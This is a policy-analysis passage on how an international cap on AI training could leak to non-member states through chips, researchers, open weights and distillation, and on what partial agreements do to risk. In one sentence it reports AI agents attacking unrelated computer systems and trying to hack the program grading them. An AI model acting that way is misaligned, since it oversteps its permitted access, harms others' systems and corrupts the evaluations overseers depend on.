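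On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule aimed at the renting of AI chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify who is using the chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Exporters also need licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain the licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). A week later the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its list of restricted buyers. It is too early to tell how these measures have affected China's supply of chips.

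Export controls left American developers free to train as fast as they could, so they had no reason to leave. A cap on training would give them one, and they would add to the existing demand for chips outside the agreement. A cap might be easier to enforce than the controls, though, if the transit countries belonged to the agreement. The controls have been largely an American effort, and reselling restricted chips is legal inside China.

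### How better algorithms shrink the task

Even a non-member that gets no new chips can do more with its old ones each year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. For example, a site might have 10,000 H100-class chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. The chips would have cost a little over $300 million in 2025, at the price Scher and colleagues give. This example assumes that they average 40% of their top speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data.

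10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

A run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. This example assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. That rate is illustrative, because Scher and colleagues say only that models trained at a fixed scale improve rapidly.

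| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Days on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 290 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 290 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 96 | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 32 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 11 | 370 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4 | 120 |

If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, the run would take 32 days after two years. If the requirement only halved each year, the run would take 72 days. At the threefold rate, a developer could reach the original capability with less than 10^24 FLOP a little over four years from now. The run would then be legal even in member countries, unless members had lowered the limit.

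Better training methods reduce the compute a developer needs, so the MIRI draft restricts research into them and lets its technical body change the limits quickly. Neither provision binds a non-member, but how fast a non-member's compute needs fall depends partly on whether it can still learn from members' research. A state with few chips may find it hard to discover better methods alone, and MIRI thinks it would take such a state many years to offset the members' compute advantage this way.

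The site in this example is also small. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, enough to fill 66 sites of this size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, so the site would need around 14 megawatts. The planned project in the United Arab Emirates is more than 300 times as large.

### Why the limits on carbon leakage mostly don't apply

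Steelmakers usually don't relocate when carbon becomes expensive because they have already paid for furnaces that last for decades. AI developers can move much more easily. OpenAI and Anthropic could train future models elsewhere when a cloud contract ends, and the cloud company they left could rent out the old chips for inference. Most of the world's AI chips are also very new, so where companies send the next ones matters more than where the existing ones are.

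Transport costs would do little to prevent leakage either. Cement is too cheap for its weight to travel far, but Chinese buyers have taken smuggled AI chips in large numbers even though, according to Epoch AI, these can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Customers in other countries can use a trained model over the internet, so AI is closer to the American electricity markets, where studies did find leakage, than to cement or steel. The incentive to leave could also be far stronger than the few dollars a tonne that drove investment out of the Chinese carbon-pricing pilots, because a developer can't pay to exceed a hard cap.

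The concentration of chip supply could hold leakage down. Four governments have jurisdiction over nearly all the companies that can make a leading AI chip, whereas dozens of countries produce coal, oil and gas, and no climate agreement could stop all of them from selling to non-members. If all four governments join and enforce a ban on exports to non-members, a developer that moves to a non-member country will find few new chips there. If one of them stays out, this protection is much weaker, and AI has hardly any of the features that kept carbon leakage low.

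### If the non-member holds no chokepoint

Suppose the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea all join, and a wealthy state with plenty of electricity stays out. The chips that state can obtain limit leakage. In an invented example, members have 95 units of the world's compute and the non-member has 5, of which it uses 1 for large training runs. Members stop large runs that had used 40 units. If the non-member then switched all its chips to large runs, training there would rise by 4 units, a leakage rate of 10%. If smugglers brought in another 3 units, the rate would be about 18%. For the rate to reach 100%, the non-member would need 41 units, about eight times what it had.

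The ceiling should fall over time, because chips fail and become obsolete and the state could not easily replace them. MIRI relies on this decline. But a government that expected an export ban could weaken the effect by stockpiling chips just before the agreement.

Even at a low leakage rate, a single dangerous training run could still take place. Abecassis and colleagues report that the G7 countries other than the United States had 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. At the speeds assumed above, that many chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days if linked together. The same researchers doubt that any one middle-sized power could keep up with the leaders under current conditions, because they project that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, on a cluster costing $20.6 billion. Under an agreement, though, the leaders would have stopped, so an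 outsider could overtake them without spending that much.

### If China or the United States stays out

If China stayed out of an agreement, it would start with about a tenth of the world's compute, its own chip factories, and years of experience getting foreign chips. Members could still reduce its chip supply considerably, since much of it comes from abroad. Rhodium expects that by 2030, under strict enforcement, American compute will be 17 times what Chinese firms can use if China's chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. So by then, China's access to compute would depend more on its own chip production than on US export enforcement.

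Those ratios also assume that the United States keeps building. If American developers stopped at a cap, China would need only enough compute to reach and pass it, which it already has. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and one-twentieth of them could complete a 10^26 run in about a month. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might buy around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. China would have planned most of that catch-up training anyway, so most of it would not be leakage. American developers would find it hard to move to China if the US government had banned the move and controlled the chips they use. Leakage would more likely come from Chinese companies that expanded to serve customers whom capped American firms could no longer satisfy.

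If the United States stayed outside the agreement, displaced training could move there almost at once. A developer in Europe or Asia could rent from an American cloud company without waiting for a new data centre, and American buyers would probably take the chips that members no longer wanted. Europe 2031 assumes, without measuring it, that if Europe raised its share of world compute by 10 percentage points, the American share would fall by about 9 and the world total would stay the same. If the same relationship held in reverse, nearly every chip Europe gave up would go to the United States. This is what we would expect if chip makers are selling everything they can produce.

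Members could respond only by restricting the parts of the chip supply chain they still controlled. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have to refuse to supply American chip companies, which are among the supply chain's largest customers, while relying on the United States for defence. Even if they did, American developers could go on training with the 72% of the world's AI compute that is already in the United States.

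## Whether researchers and know-how would move to non-members

A non-member with plenty of chips still needs people who can train a leading model, and few people have done that at the largest scale. Most AI researchers have stayed where they were when governments made life harder for them, but no government has yet banned their main line of work. A non-member might need only a few hundred researchers, and it could learn a great deal from published papers and models without hiring anyone.

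### How many people matter and where they work

Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research their draft would ban. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and report a common belief that only hundreds of these are critical. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a leading model. That is one executive's opinion, but his job included hiring such people.

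The figure of 5,000 is rough. Scher and colleagues added up the contributor lists for six models, got 2,708, and raised the total because companies such as Anthropic and xAI publish too little for their contributors to be counted. The lists also include people who do no research. The Economist found marketing, design and leadership staff among 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5.

Broader counts depend almost entirely on how AI researchers are defined. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, using data that leave out China. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports an estimate of 30,000 active AI researchers in China, which the data firm Digital Science considers the largest pool of any country. The two sources clearly use different definitions, so their numbers can't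 be ranked together.

Conference papers allow a more consistent comparison. The now-closed think tank MacroPolo traced where authors at NeurIPS, perhaps the world's top AI conference, had studied and worked. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives MacroPolo's results for 2019 and 2022. The Economist applied the same method to 600 randomly chosen papers from 2025.

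| Year | Authors working in the US | Authors working in China | Authors with a first degree from China | Share of those graduates working or studying in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 29% | about a third |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | nearly half | 58% |
| 2025 | 32% | 37% | half | 68% |

The table may exaggerate China's rise. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers to be promoted, while many of the best American researchers now work in companies that publish little.

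An agreement that included both the United States and China would cover about 69% of the researchers in the 2025 sample. A wealthy state outside it would probably start with a small workforce. Stanford HAI counts only 3,430 AI authors and inventors in Saudi Arabia and 3,090 in the United Arab Emirates, so either country would have to recruit heavily. But if the United States or China stayed out, that country would already have a full research workforce before anyone moved there.

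### What has made researchers move

Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers who had earned their first degrees in China and worked at American institutions in 2019. Over the next six years, they faced visa delays, pandemic travel bans and a series of espionage prosecutions, many of which collapsed. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 had gone elsewhere.

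This is the closest evidence for AI because it tracks the relevant researchers, but all of them could continue their research in the United States, whereas a cap would end some of it. The few who left also had an outsized effect. One of them, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI in 2023 and has since raised more than a billion dollars to build the Kimi models.

Younger researchers may be more willing to move. The Economist found that the share of Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

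Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026), in *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, studied the 356 researchers who wrote the main papers of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. About 70% of those who had worked in more than one country ended up in China. This figure can't show how often researchers in general return to China, because people who work for a Chinese company are likely to live there.

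Taxes offer a cleaner test of how strongly top inventors respond to national policy. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016) used American and European patent records from 1977 onwards. Their method relied on changes in top tax rates affecting star inventors much more than less successful ones. They estimated that when the share of top income kept after tax in a country rises by 1%, the number of star inventors working there rises by about 0.03% among those from that country and about 1% among foreigners.

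If a country cut its top tax rate from 50% to 45%, inventors would keep 55 cents of each extra dollar instead of 50, or 10% more. The number of home-grown star inventors there would rise by about 0.3% and the number of foreign ones by about 10%. Inventors at multinational companies responded more strongly to taxes, but inventors were less sensitive to taxes in a country where their employer did much of its research.

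This evidence suggests that AI companies in the United States are vulnerable to losing researchers. Only about 35% of 2025 NeurIPS authors at American institutions had an American first degree, so most of the rest were probably foreigners in the relevant sense. However, a tax cut doesn't change the job itself, while a researcher who moves to escape a cap also needs an employer with chips.

A restriction on stem-cell research comes closer to a limit on the work itself. In August 2001 the United States limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used publication data to estimate what American output would have been without the policy. Actual output was 35 to 40% below that estimate, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at elite universities and Americans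 with foreign collaborators led the recovery.

Some stem-cell scientists got round the restriction without emigrating, by working with people in other countries. AI researchers could do this even more easily because they can operate a distant data centre over the internet. But the stem-cell policy only withdrew federal money, and privately funded research remained legal. AI companies hardly depend on federal grants, so an AI agreement would have to ban the work outright to have a similar effect.

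The collapse of the Soviet Union left thousands of weapons scientists with little or no pay. Western governments feared that some would work for hostile states, and in 1994 they helped set up the International Science and Technology Center to pay the scientists for peaceful research. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) reports a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and Western assistance significantly reduced that likelihood. The scientists' survey answers may differ from what they would actually do.

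Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, studied a programme funded by the financier George Soros that gave $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists. At the margin, a grant more than doubled a scientist's publications and made them more likely to stay in science. Such a small sum worked because Soviet salaries had collapsed. Money may also keep leading AI researchers in place, but it would take much larger sums because they are among the best-paid employees in the world.

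### Visa rules and exit bans

According to Stanford HAI, the United States' net inflow of AI authors and inventors, as a twelve-month rolling average, fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Even if those are monthly figures, the 2022 inflow would have added less than 2% a year to the American total. Visa rules alone can't explain the fall, since pay and opportunities elsewhere changed too, but companies take the rules seriously. Anthropic named American immigration policy as a risk in its stock market listing documents, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it*.

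Since early 2026 China has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). In September officials began telling some executives in AI and chip making that their spouses and children also needed permission to leave the country, even for short trips.

New Chinese border rules took effect the same month. The government can now stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger industrial or technological security, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Those who commit crimes against national security while abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return.

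Nobody has yet measured the effects of these limits. They could backfire, since Bloomberg suggests that ambitious specialists may now leave early in their careers, before the state considers them important. A future AI agreement could also prompt early departures if researchers saw it coming years in advance. If China joined, though, it would already have a system for keeping AI staff from moving to a non-member.

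### The duty not to assist

MIRI intends the duty not to assist banned research to still apply to researchers who move abroad. The clause covers funding, teaching, equipping, hosting, supervising and publishing such research, as well as arranging collaborations. The list is long because a project can be spread over several countries. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of those countries would have to stop its own part.

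Researchers would risk arrest if they did banned work, even after moving to a non-member. Members would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states. American and Chinese officials could check compliance by interviewing researchers who had worked on restricted topics, monitoring where they worked, and placing auditors in high-risk organisations.

The treaty text is narrower than MIRI's description of it. The duty not to assist binds member states, and the clause on penalties refers to domestic researchers and organisations. To prosecute an engineer who had emigrated, a member would probably need a law that applied to its citizens abroad. American export law already restricts some transfers of know-how, because its rule on "deemed exports" treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export that needs a licence.

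MIRI would also have members pay for former AI developers to work in safer research, which would make them more expensive for a holdout to hire. If 5,000 people cost $1 million a year each, a made-up figure, the total would be $5 billion a year, less than Abecassis and colleagues project the most expensive single training run will cost by 2028. But the few hundred people a holdout most wanted would each cost much more, and the holdout could spend its whole budget on them while members had to pay for everyone.

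### Objections to the duty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on compute would fail without it. Their draft would restrict research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, only if it advances general capabilities towards superintelligence. It could be hard to tell which research does, since a better way to train a medical model may also work for a general one. A ban on teaching and publishing would therefore put some ordinary academic work at risk, and the agreement's technical body could later change which research is restricted.

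Since 1946 the United States has treated information about making nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone creates it, a rule known as "born secret". Whether the rule violates free speech remains unsettled. The government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on the issue.

Freedom of movement raises a separate problem. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) gives everyone the right to leave any country, but allows restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for national security. The duty under MIRI's rules is milder than an exit ban because a researcher could still emigrate and take a different job. But officials who already interviewed researchers and monitored their employment would find it easier to introduce exit bans later.

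The duty would also be hard to enforce against individuals. A holdout would be unlikely to extradite researchers it had recruited. The threat of arrest deters people who want to visit family or eventually return home, but it does little to deter a Chinese citizen in California from moving back to China if China hasn't joined. Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers using common hardware might escape notice. The duty would probably do more to stop companies from opening laboratories abroad, because a company usually has offices, bank accounts and customers that members can reach.

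### How know-how moves without people

The NeurIPS conference accepted about a quarter of the more than 21,000 papers that researchers submitted in 2025. Anyone in a non-member country can read the accepted papers, but they often leave out what a competitor would most like to know. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only 4.

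Some knowledge spreads mainly when people work together. An engineer might learn from colleagues how to tell when a huge training run is about to fail, and never write it down. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst, Li, who calls this the "tacit layer" and expects it to stop spreading as visa and travel restrictions tighten. This is probably the hardest know-how to replace for a non-member that can't recruit.

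Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters so others can download them, run the model and train it further. Among the notable models of 2025, unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release, after access over the internet. Much of this know-how now comes from China. Sheehan and Zhuang report that many American start-ups build on Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen models. Once thousands of people have copies, members of an agreement could not recall them, so a non-member would keep whatever developers had published before the agreement took effect.

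A holdout can also use distillation to learn from a model that its developer keeps secret, as long as it can ask that model questions and train its own on the answers. DeepSeek showed how well this works in its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained one medium-sized model mainly by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, and another of the same size on answers from its much larger R1 model. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the first scored 47% and the second 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself.

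In that case, DeepSeek was copying its own model, which it had full access to. How much developers gain by copying foreign rivals is harder to establish. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that the United States and China have each accused the other of stealing AI capabilities. InternetUA reports that China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed users' questions on to Anthropic's Claude. Members could make distillation harder by denying non-members access to their models. Scher and colleagues mention this option, but their draft does not require it.

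### Why a holdout could slow down

Less know-how would reach non-members through each of these routes once the leaders stop. Members bound by a cap would have no stronger models to release or let others query, and if they obeyed a research ban, they would publish fewer new methods. Leakage could become negative this way, as in Gan's model of a follower that partly learns from the leader.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Measure capability in units, and let the leader gain 10 a year. The holdout starts 10 units behind. Each year it gains 6 units from its own research and closes 40% of the gap by copying:

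holdout's yearly gain = 6 + 0.4 × gap at the start of the year

| Year | Leader, no agreement | Holdout, no agreement | Leader, stopped by a cap | Holdout after the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 106 |
| 3 | 130 | 120 | 100 | 112 |

After the first year the holdout has nothing left to copy, so it gains 6 units a year instead of 10. By year three it has overtaken the leader, but at 112 units it is 8 below where it would have been without the agreement. If researchers from member states joined it and raised its own yearly progress from 6 units to 10, it would reach 124, 4 units more than without the agreement.

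A holdout that could no longer copy others' methods might run more training experiments to find its own. Its use of compute could then rise even as its capabilities fell behind their earlier path, so leakage would be positive if measured in FLOP but negative if measured by capability.

Patent evidence conflicts on how much a follower depends on the leader. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents* concludes that China still learns more from America than America does from China. Yet Stanford HAI reports that American patents frequently cite Chinese ones, while Chinese patents cite American ones much less. Most AI patents are also not cited until two or three years have passed, when the method may be out of date.

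Evidence from DeepSeek suggests that China could do a lot alone. Johnston and Zegart found that 145 of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers they could trace had never worked outside China. The Economist reports that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree. This shows that a company can recruit at home, but it is little evidence of where the company's ideas come from, because its researchers could still read American papers and use American models.

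Fortune (2026) quotes Stanford's conclusion that China appears to have nearly erased the American lead. The small gap could mean that Chinese companies are now about as inventive as American ones, or that they copy quickly. An American pause would show which explanation is right, because Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed after catching up only if they were inventive.

If China stayed out of the agreement, its AI progress would probably slow only modestly, because many of its own researchers now work at the frontier. The United States might slow even less, since its leading companies rely mostly on their own secret research. A smaller state that had depended on foreign models and training could lose much more.

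### If AI systems do the research

Leading developers want AI to take over much of the work of improving AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's listing documents as making this its core business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Scher and colleagues (2025) cited independent experts whose median forecasts for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033.

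Automation could at first make each person more important. If AI systems did 90% of the work in a research project and people did the 10% that AI systems couldn't yet do, a team of 50 could do what once took 500. A holdout that hired those 50 would gain far more than it would from hiring 50 people today, as long as it had enough chips to run both the AI systems and its experiments.

If AI could do all of the research, the holdout would hardly need to recruit people, only a sufficiently capable model and enough chips to run many copies of it. Paid placements and the threat of arrest would then do little to slow it, and control over chips would matter more. Limiting training runs would not be enough either, because AI systems can design new methods during inference. Scher and colleagues accept that once such systems existed, an agreement would also have to restrict inference, which they say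 would require more invasive measures.

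## What an agreement without a major developer does to the risk

A leakage rate shows how much restricted training moves abroad. For carbon dioxide, the leakage rate almost determines how much good an agreement does, because warming depends on total world emissions. The harm from AI may instead depend on how many capable systems exist, on who builds the first very powerful one, or on how careless the least careful builder is. An agreement without a major developer can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, even with no leakage.

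### If every capable system adds to the risk

Some AI harms accumulate roughly as carbon does, because each capable system gives criminals another tool and its developer another chance to make a serious mistake. To use invented numbers, suppose the world would have 15 such systems, 10 in member states and 5 outside, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster.

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − 0.99^(number of systems)

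With 15 systems the chance is 14%. If members build none of their 10, the 5 systems outside leave a chance of 4.9%. Leakage of 20% would add 2 systems outside and raise the chance to 6.8%, and leakage of 100% would bring it back to 14%. In this case the leakage rate is a good guide to whether a partial agreement helps, which it does as long as the rate stays below 100%.

A single holdout can matter more for misuse than for other risks, because an attacker needs only one model that is capable enough. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone, and said people could already reproduce the vulnerability in question with rival systems. If that was right, the suspension did little to stop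 a determined attacker. A holdout that sold access to an equally capable model could undo members' restraint in the same way.

### If it matters who gets there first

Some people expect the first developer of a sufficiently powerful system to gain a lasting military or economic advantage. Suppose members were ahead before the agreement, and the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a member develops the system first and 20% if the holdout does. Once members stop, the holdout develops it first, so the risk doubles even though the world trains less and no training has moved to the holdout. The extra time might make the holdout's system safer, but it would have to halve the holdout's risk to bring it back to 10%. If both sides were equally careful and trustworthy, the change of leader would not add risk, and any delay would be a gain.

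In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also expects carefully built systems to be among the best defences against careless or malicious ones. Members of an agreement that stopped training would keep their existing models, but those would be a poor defence if the holdout's newer models were much stronger.

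In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model does not obviously lead to military domination, since factories, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

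Much of this disagreement depends on how fast a lead grows. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are increasingly able to help build their successors. A lead of a few months could widen quickly if that feedback is strong, but if it is weak, a rival would probably catch up before the leader could turn better models into better weapons or factories.

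### If the least careful builder decides the outcome

One badly built system might be enough to cause a catastrophe for everyone. If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a sixth has a 50% chance, the combined risk is about 52%. An agreement that stops the five careful developers only lowers the risk to 50%, while one that stops the careless developer and four of the others lowers it to 1%. Both agreements stop five developers and have zero leakage, so the leakage rate doesn't distinguish a nearly useless agreement from an excellent one.

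MIRI argues that one incautious project outside an agreement could cancel out the caution of every member, and that under partial adoption the most responsible developers slow down while the reckless ones carry on. This argument depends on non-members being less careful than members, which seems plausible because a government that worries about AI has more reason to join. But a government could stay out because it distrusts the inspectors or the other members, and its developers might be no more careless than those in member countries.

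The careless developer could also be a party to the agreement. Amodei describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the program that was grading them. He says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. An agreement that bound only American companies would at least have covered the developers involved in the incidents he names.

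MIRI also believes that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, so even a careful developer would probably fail. On that view, it hardly matters who builds it. If each of the six developers had a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping five of them would still leave a 90% risk, and a partial agreement could mainly offer more time.

### Delay gained

If members are ahead when they stop, the time they gain is:

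delay gained = date when the fastest non-member reaches the dangerous capability − date when members would have reached it

The table uses illustrative numbers. Without an agreement, members would have reached the dangerous capability in month 24 and the holdout in month 32.

| After members stop | Holdout reaches the capability | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| The holdout carries on as planned | month 32 | 8 months |
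| Chips and researchers move to the holdout | month 28 | 4 months |
| The holdout has less to copy | month 38 | 14 months |
| Enough moves for the holdout to beat the members' old schedule | month 22 | −2 months |

In the last case, the world reaches the danger two months sooner than it would have with no agreement. Several of these effects could also happen at once. If the arriving chips and researchers sped the holdout up by 4 months but having less to copy slowed it by 6, it would reach the danger in month 34, a delay of 10 months.

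The formula gives the wrong answer if the leading country is the one that stays out. Suppose the United States would reach the capability in month 24 and all other countries in month 32, and all the others stop. The formula gives a delay of −8 months, but the agreement hasn't made the capability arrive any earlier. The delay is the difference between the dates the capability is first reached anywhere in the world with and without the agreement. The United States still reaches it in month 24, so the delay is zero. It would be negative if chips displaced from the other countries sped up American developers, and positive only if those developers had been learning a good deal from the countries that stopped.

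A related measure is breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build a bomb after deciding to go ahead. The old nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep it at a year or more. *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* proposes similar controls for AI. Because breakout time starts at the decision, it measures how much warning others would have. A holdout that is already training as fast as it can has made that decision, so only the date it finishes still matters.

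### How far behind the fastest non-member is

Scher and colleagues estimate that another country would catch up six months after a halt by the United States alone, and probably a couple of years after a joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere. Both figures are rough, and they measure how soon a follower would reach the level at which the leader stopped. The delay in reaching a dangerous capability also depends on how fast the follower advances from there. If the United States halts alone when it would have needed another 18 months to reach that capability, and the follower needs 24 months from the same level, the delay is 6 + 24 − 18 = 12 months.

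Estimates from late 2026 put China's lag at a similar length. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the gap at several months or more and attributes it partly to a shortage of compute. Ahmed's upper figure of nine months falls in the same range.

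The gap looks smaller when measured by test scores. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind US models in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% by October, though it appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper.

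Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. If the leaders' scores rise by 1% a month, a 6% gap is about six months, but at 3% a month it is two. Scores also bunch together near the top of a test, so the gap can shrink even if the follower is still as many months behind. A single release can also change the result. The June figure came after a model from the Chinese company Zhipu took first place in a ranking of how well AI agents write code. China no longer trailed on that skill, so the date when a holdout reaches a dangerous capability may depend heavily on which capability it is.

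If China stayed outside an agreement, the fastest non-member company would be one of many. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens in China. If the leading Chinese company ran out of chips or lost its best staff, another could take its place within months. An estimate based on one company's difficulties would therefore exaggerate the delay to Chinese AI development.

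Whether six to twelve months is useful depends on how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore probably require a deal with China (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Six months from an American halt is too short by either standard. The couple of years from a joint halt would satisfy Amodei's standard but not Lifland's.

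### Whether stopping alone lets the reckless lead

Opponents of a pause have argued since at least 2023 that any realistic version would leave out major countries. They expect that the least cautious researchers would then move to those countries or work for them remotely, and that governments outside the pause would invest more in AI to take advantage of it. If they are right, leakage would also make the work less safe, because it would shift to the people least likely to be careful.

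The argument returned in a different form in late 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that SURA includes the idea that a country worried about AI should ban or heavily restrict it even if it expects others, such as China, to keep racing. Alexander objects to stopping with no plan for what happens next.

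By Mowshowitz's account, Alexander divides strategies into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, everything else. In his view, Plan A would be best but probably won't happen, so much of the hope rests on Plan C, in which the companies that care most about safety stay ahead and use their lead carefully. If those companies or their governments stop alone, they give up that hope, and Alexander thinks SURA also makes Plan A less likely. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that Plan A is unlikely, but he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even under Plan C, partly because people who resign in protest draw attention to the danger.

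Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that Plan C is in practice the same as the openly nationalistic plan to win the race. In both, people who consider themselves the good guys speed up so that others don't get there first. In his reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

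Alexander's case depends on the leaders being more careful than their pursuers and on their lead being long enough to use. The evidence that the leaders are more careful is weak, and almost any developer can believe this about itself. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both think this way, reasoning meant to keep the careful side ahead makes both sides go faster. A lead of 6 to 12 months is long enough for a short slowdown near the end, but not for the years that Lifland thinks necessary.

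The strongest argument against stopping alone is about timing. A lead is more useful when AI is close to being dangerous, because that is when the leader most needs room to slow down. A country that pauses too early, persuades no one else to pause and lets its rival catch up will not have that room when it needs it.

### Pauses that end if nobody follows

A country or company could also stop first and start again if others don't follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks a weak version of this idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller-scale research into new capabilities. It defines the pause to suit its own organisation, which is far easier than negotiating a definition with everybody else. It moves staff to safety work and products instead of dismissing them,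 and resumes training if others don't pause in response.

The promise to resume could change a holdout's choice. For example, a holdout might most want to race alone but prefer everyone stopping to a race between both sides.

| | If the leader stops for good | If the leader resumes unless the holdout stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Holdout continues** | The holdout races alone | Both race |
| **Holdout stops** | Both stop | Both stop |

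A holdout that would rather see everyone stop than race will still continue if the leader stops for good. If the leader will resume unless the holdout stops too, the holdout does better by stopping, as long as the leader would quickly notice if it didn't. A holdout that would rather race will continue in either case, and the leader only loses time by pausing.

Nobody knows how many governments have the first set of preferences. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility assumes in its report that leaders would rather pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would soon detect any cheating. That assumption is reasonable for studying whether a pause could work technically, but it leaves out the hardest political question, which is whether leaders actually have those preferences.

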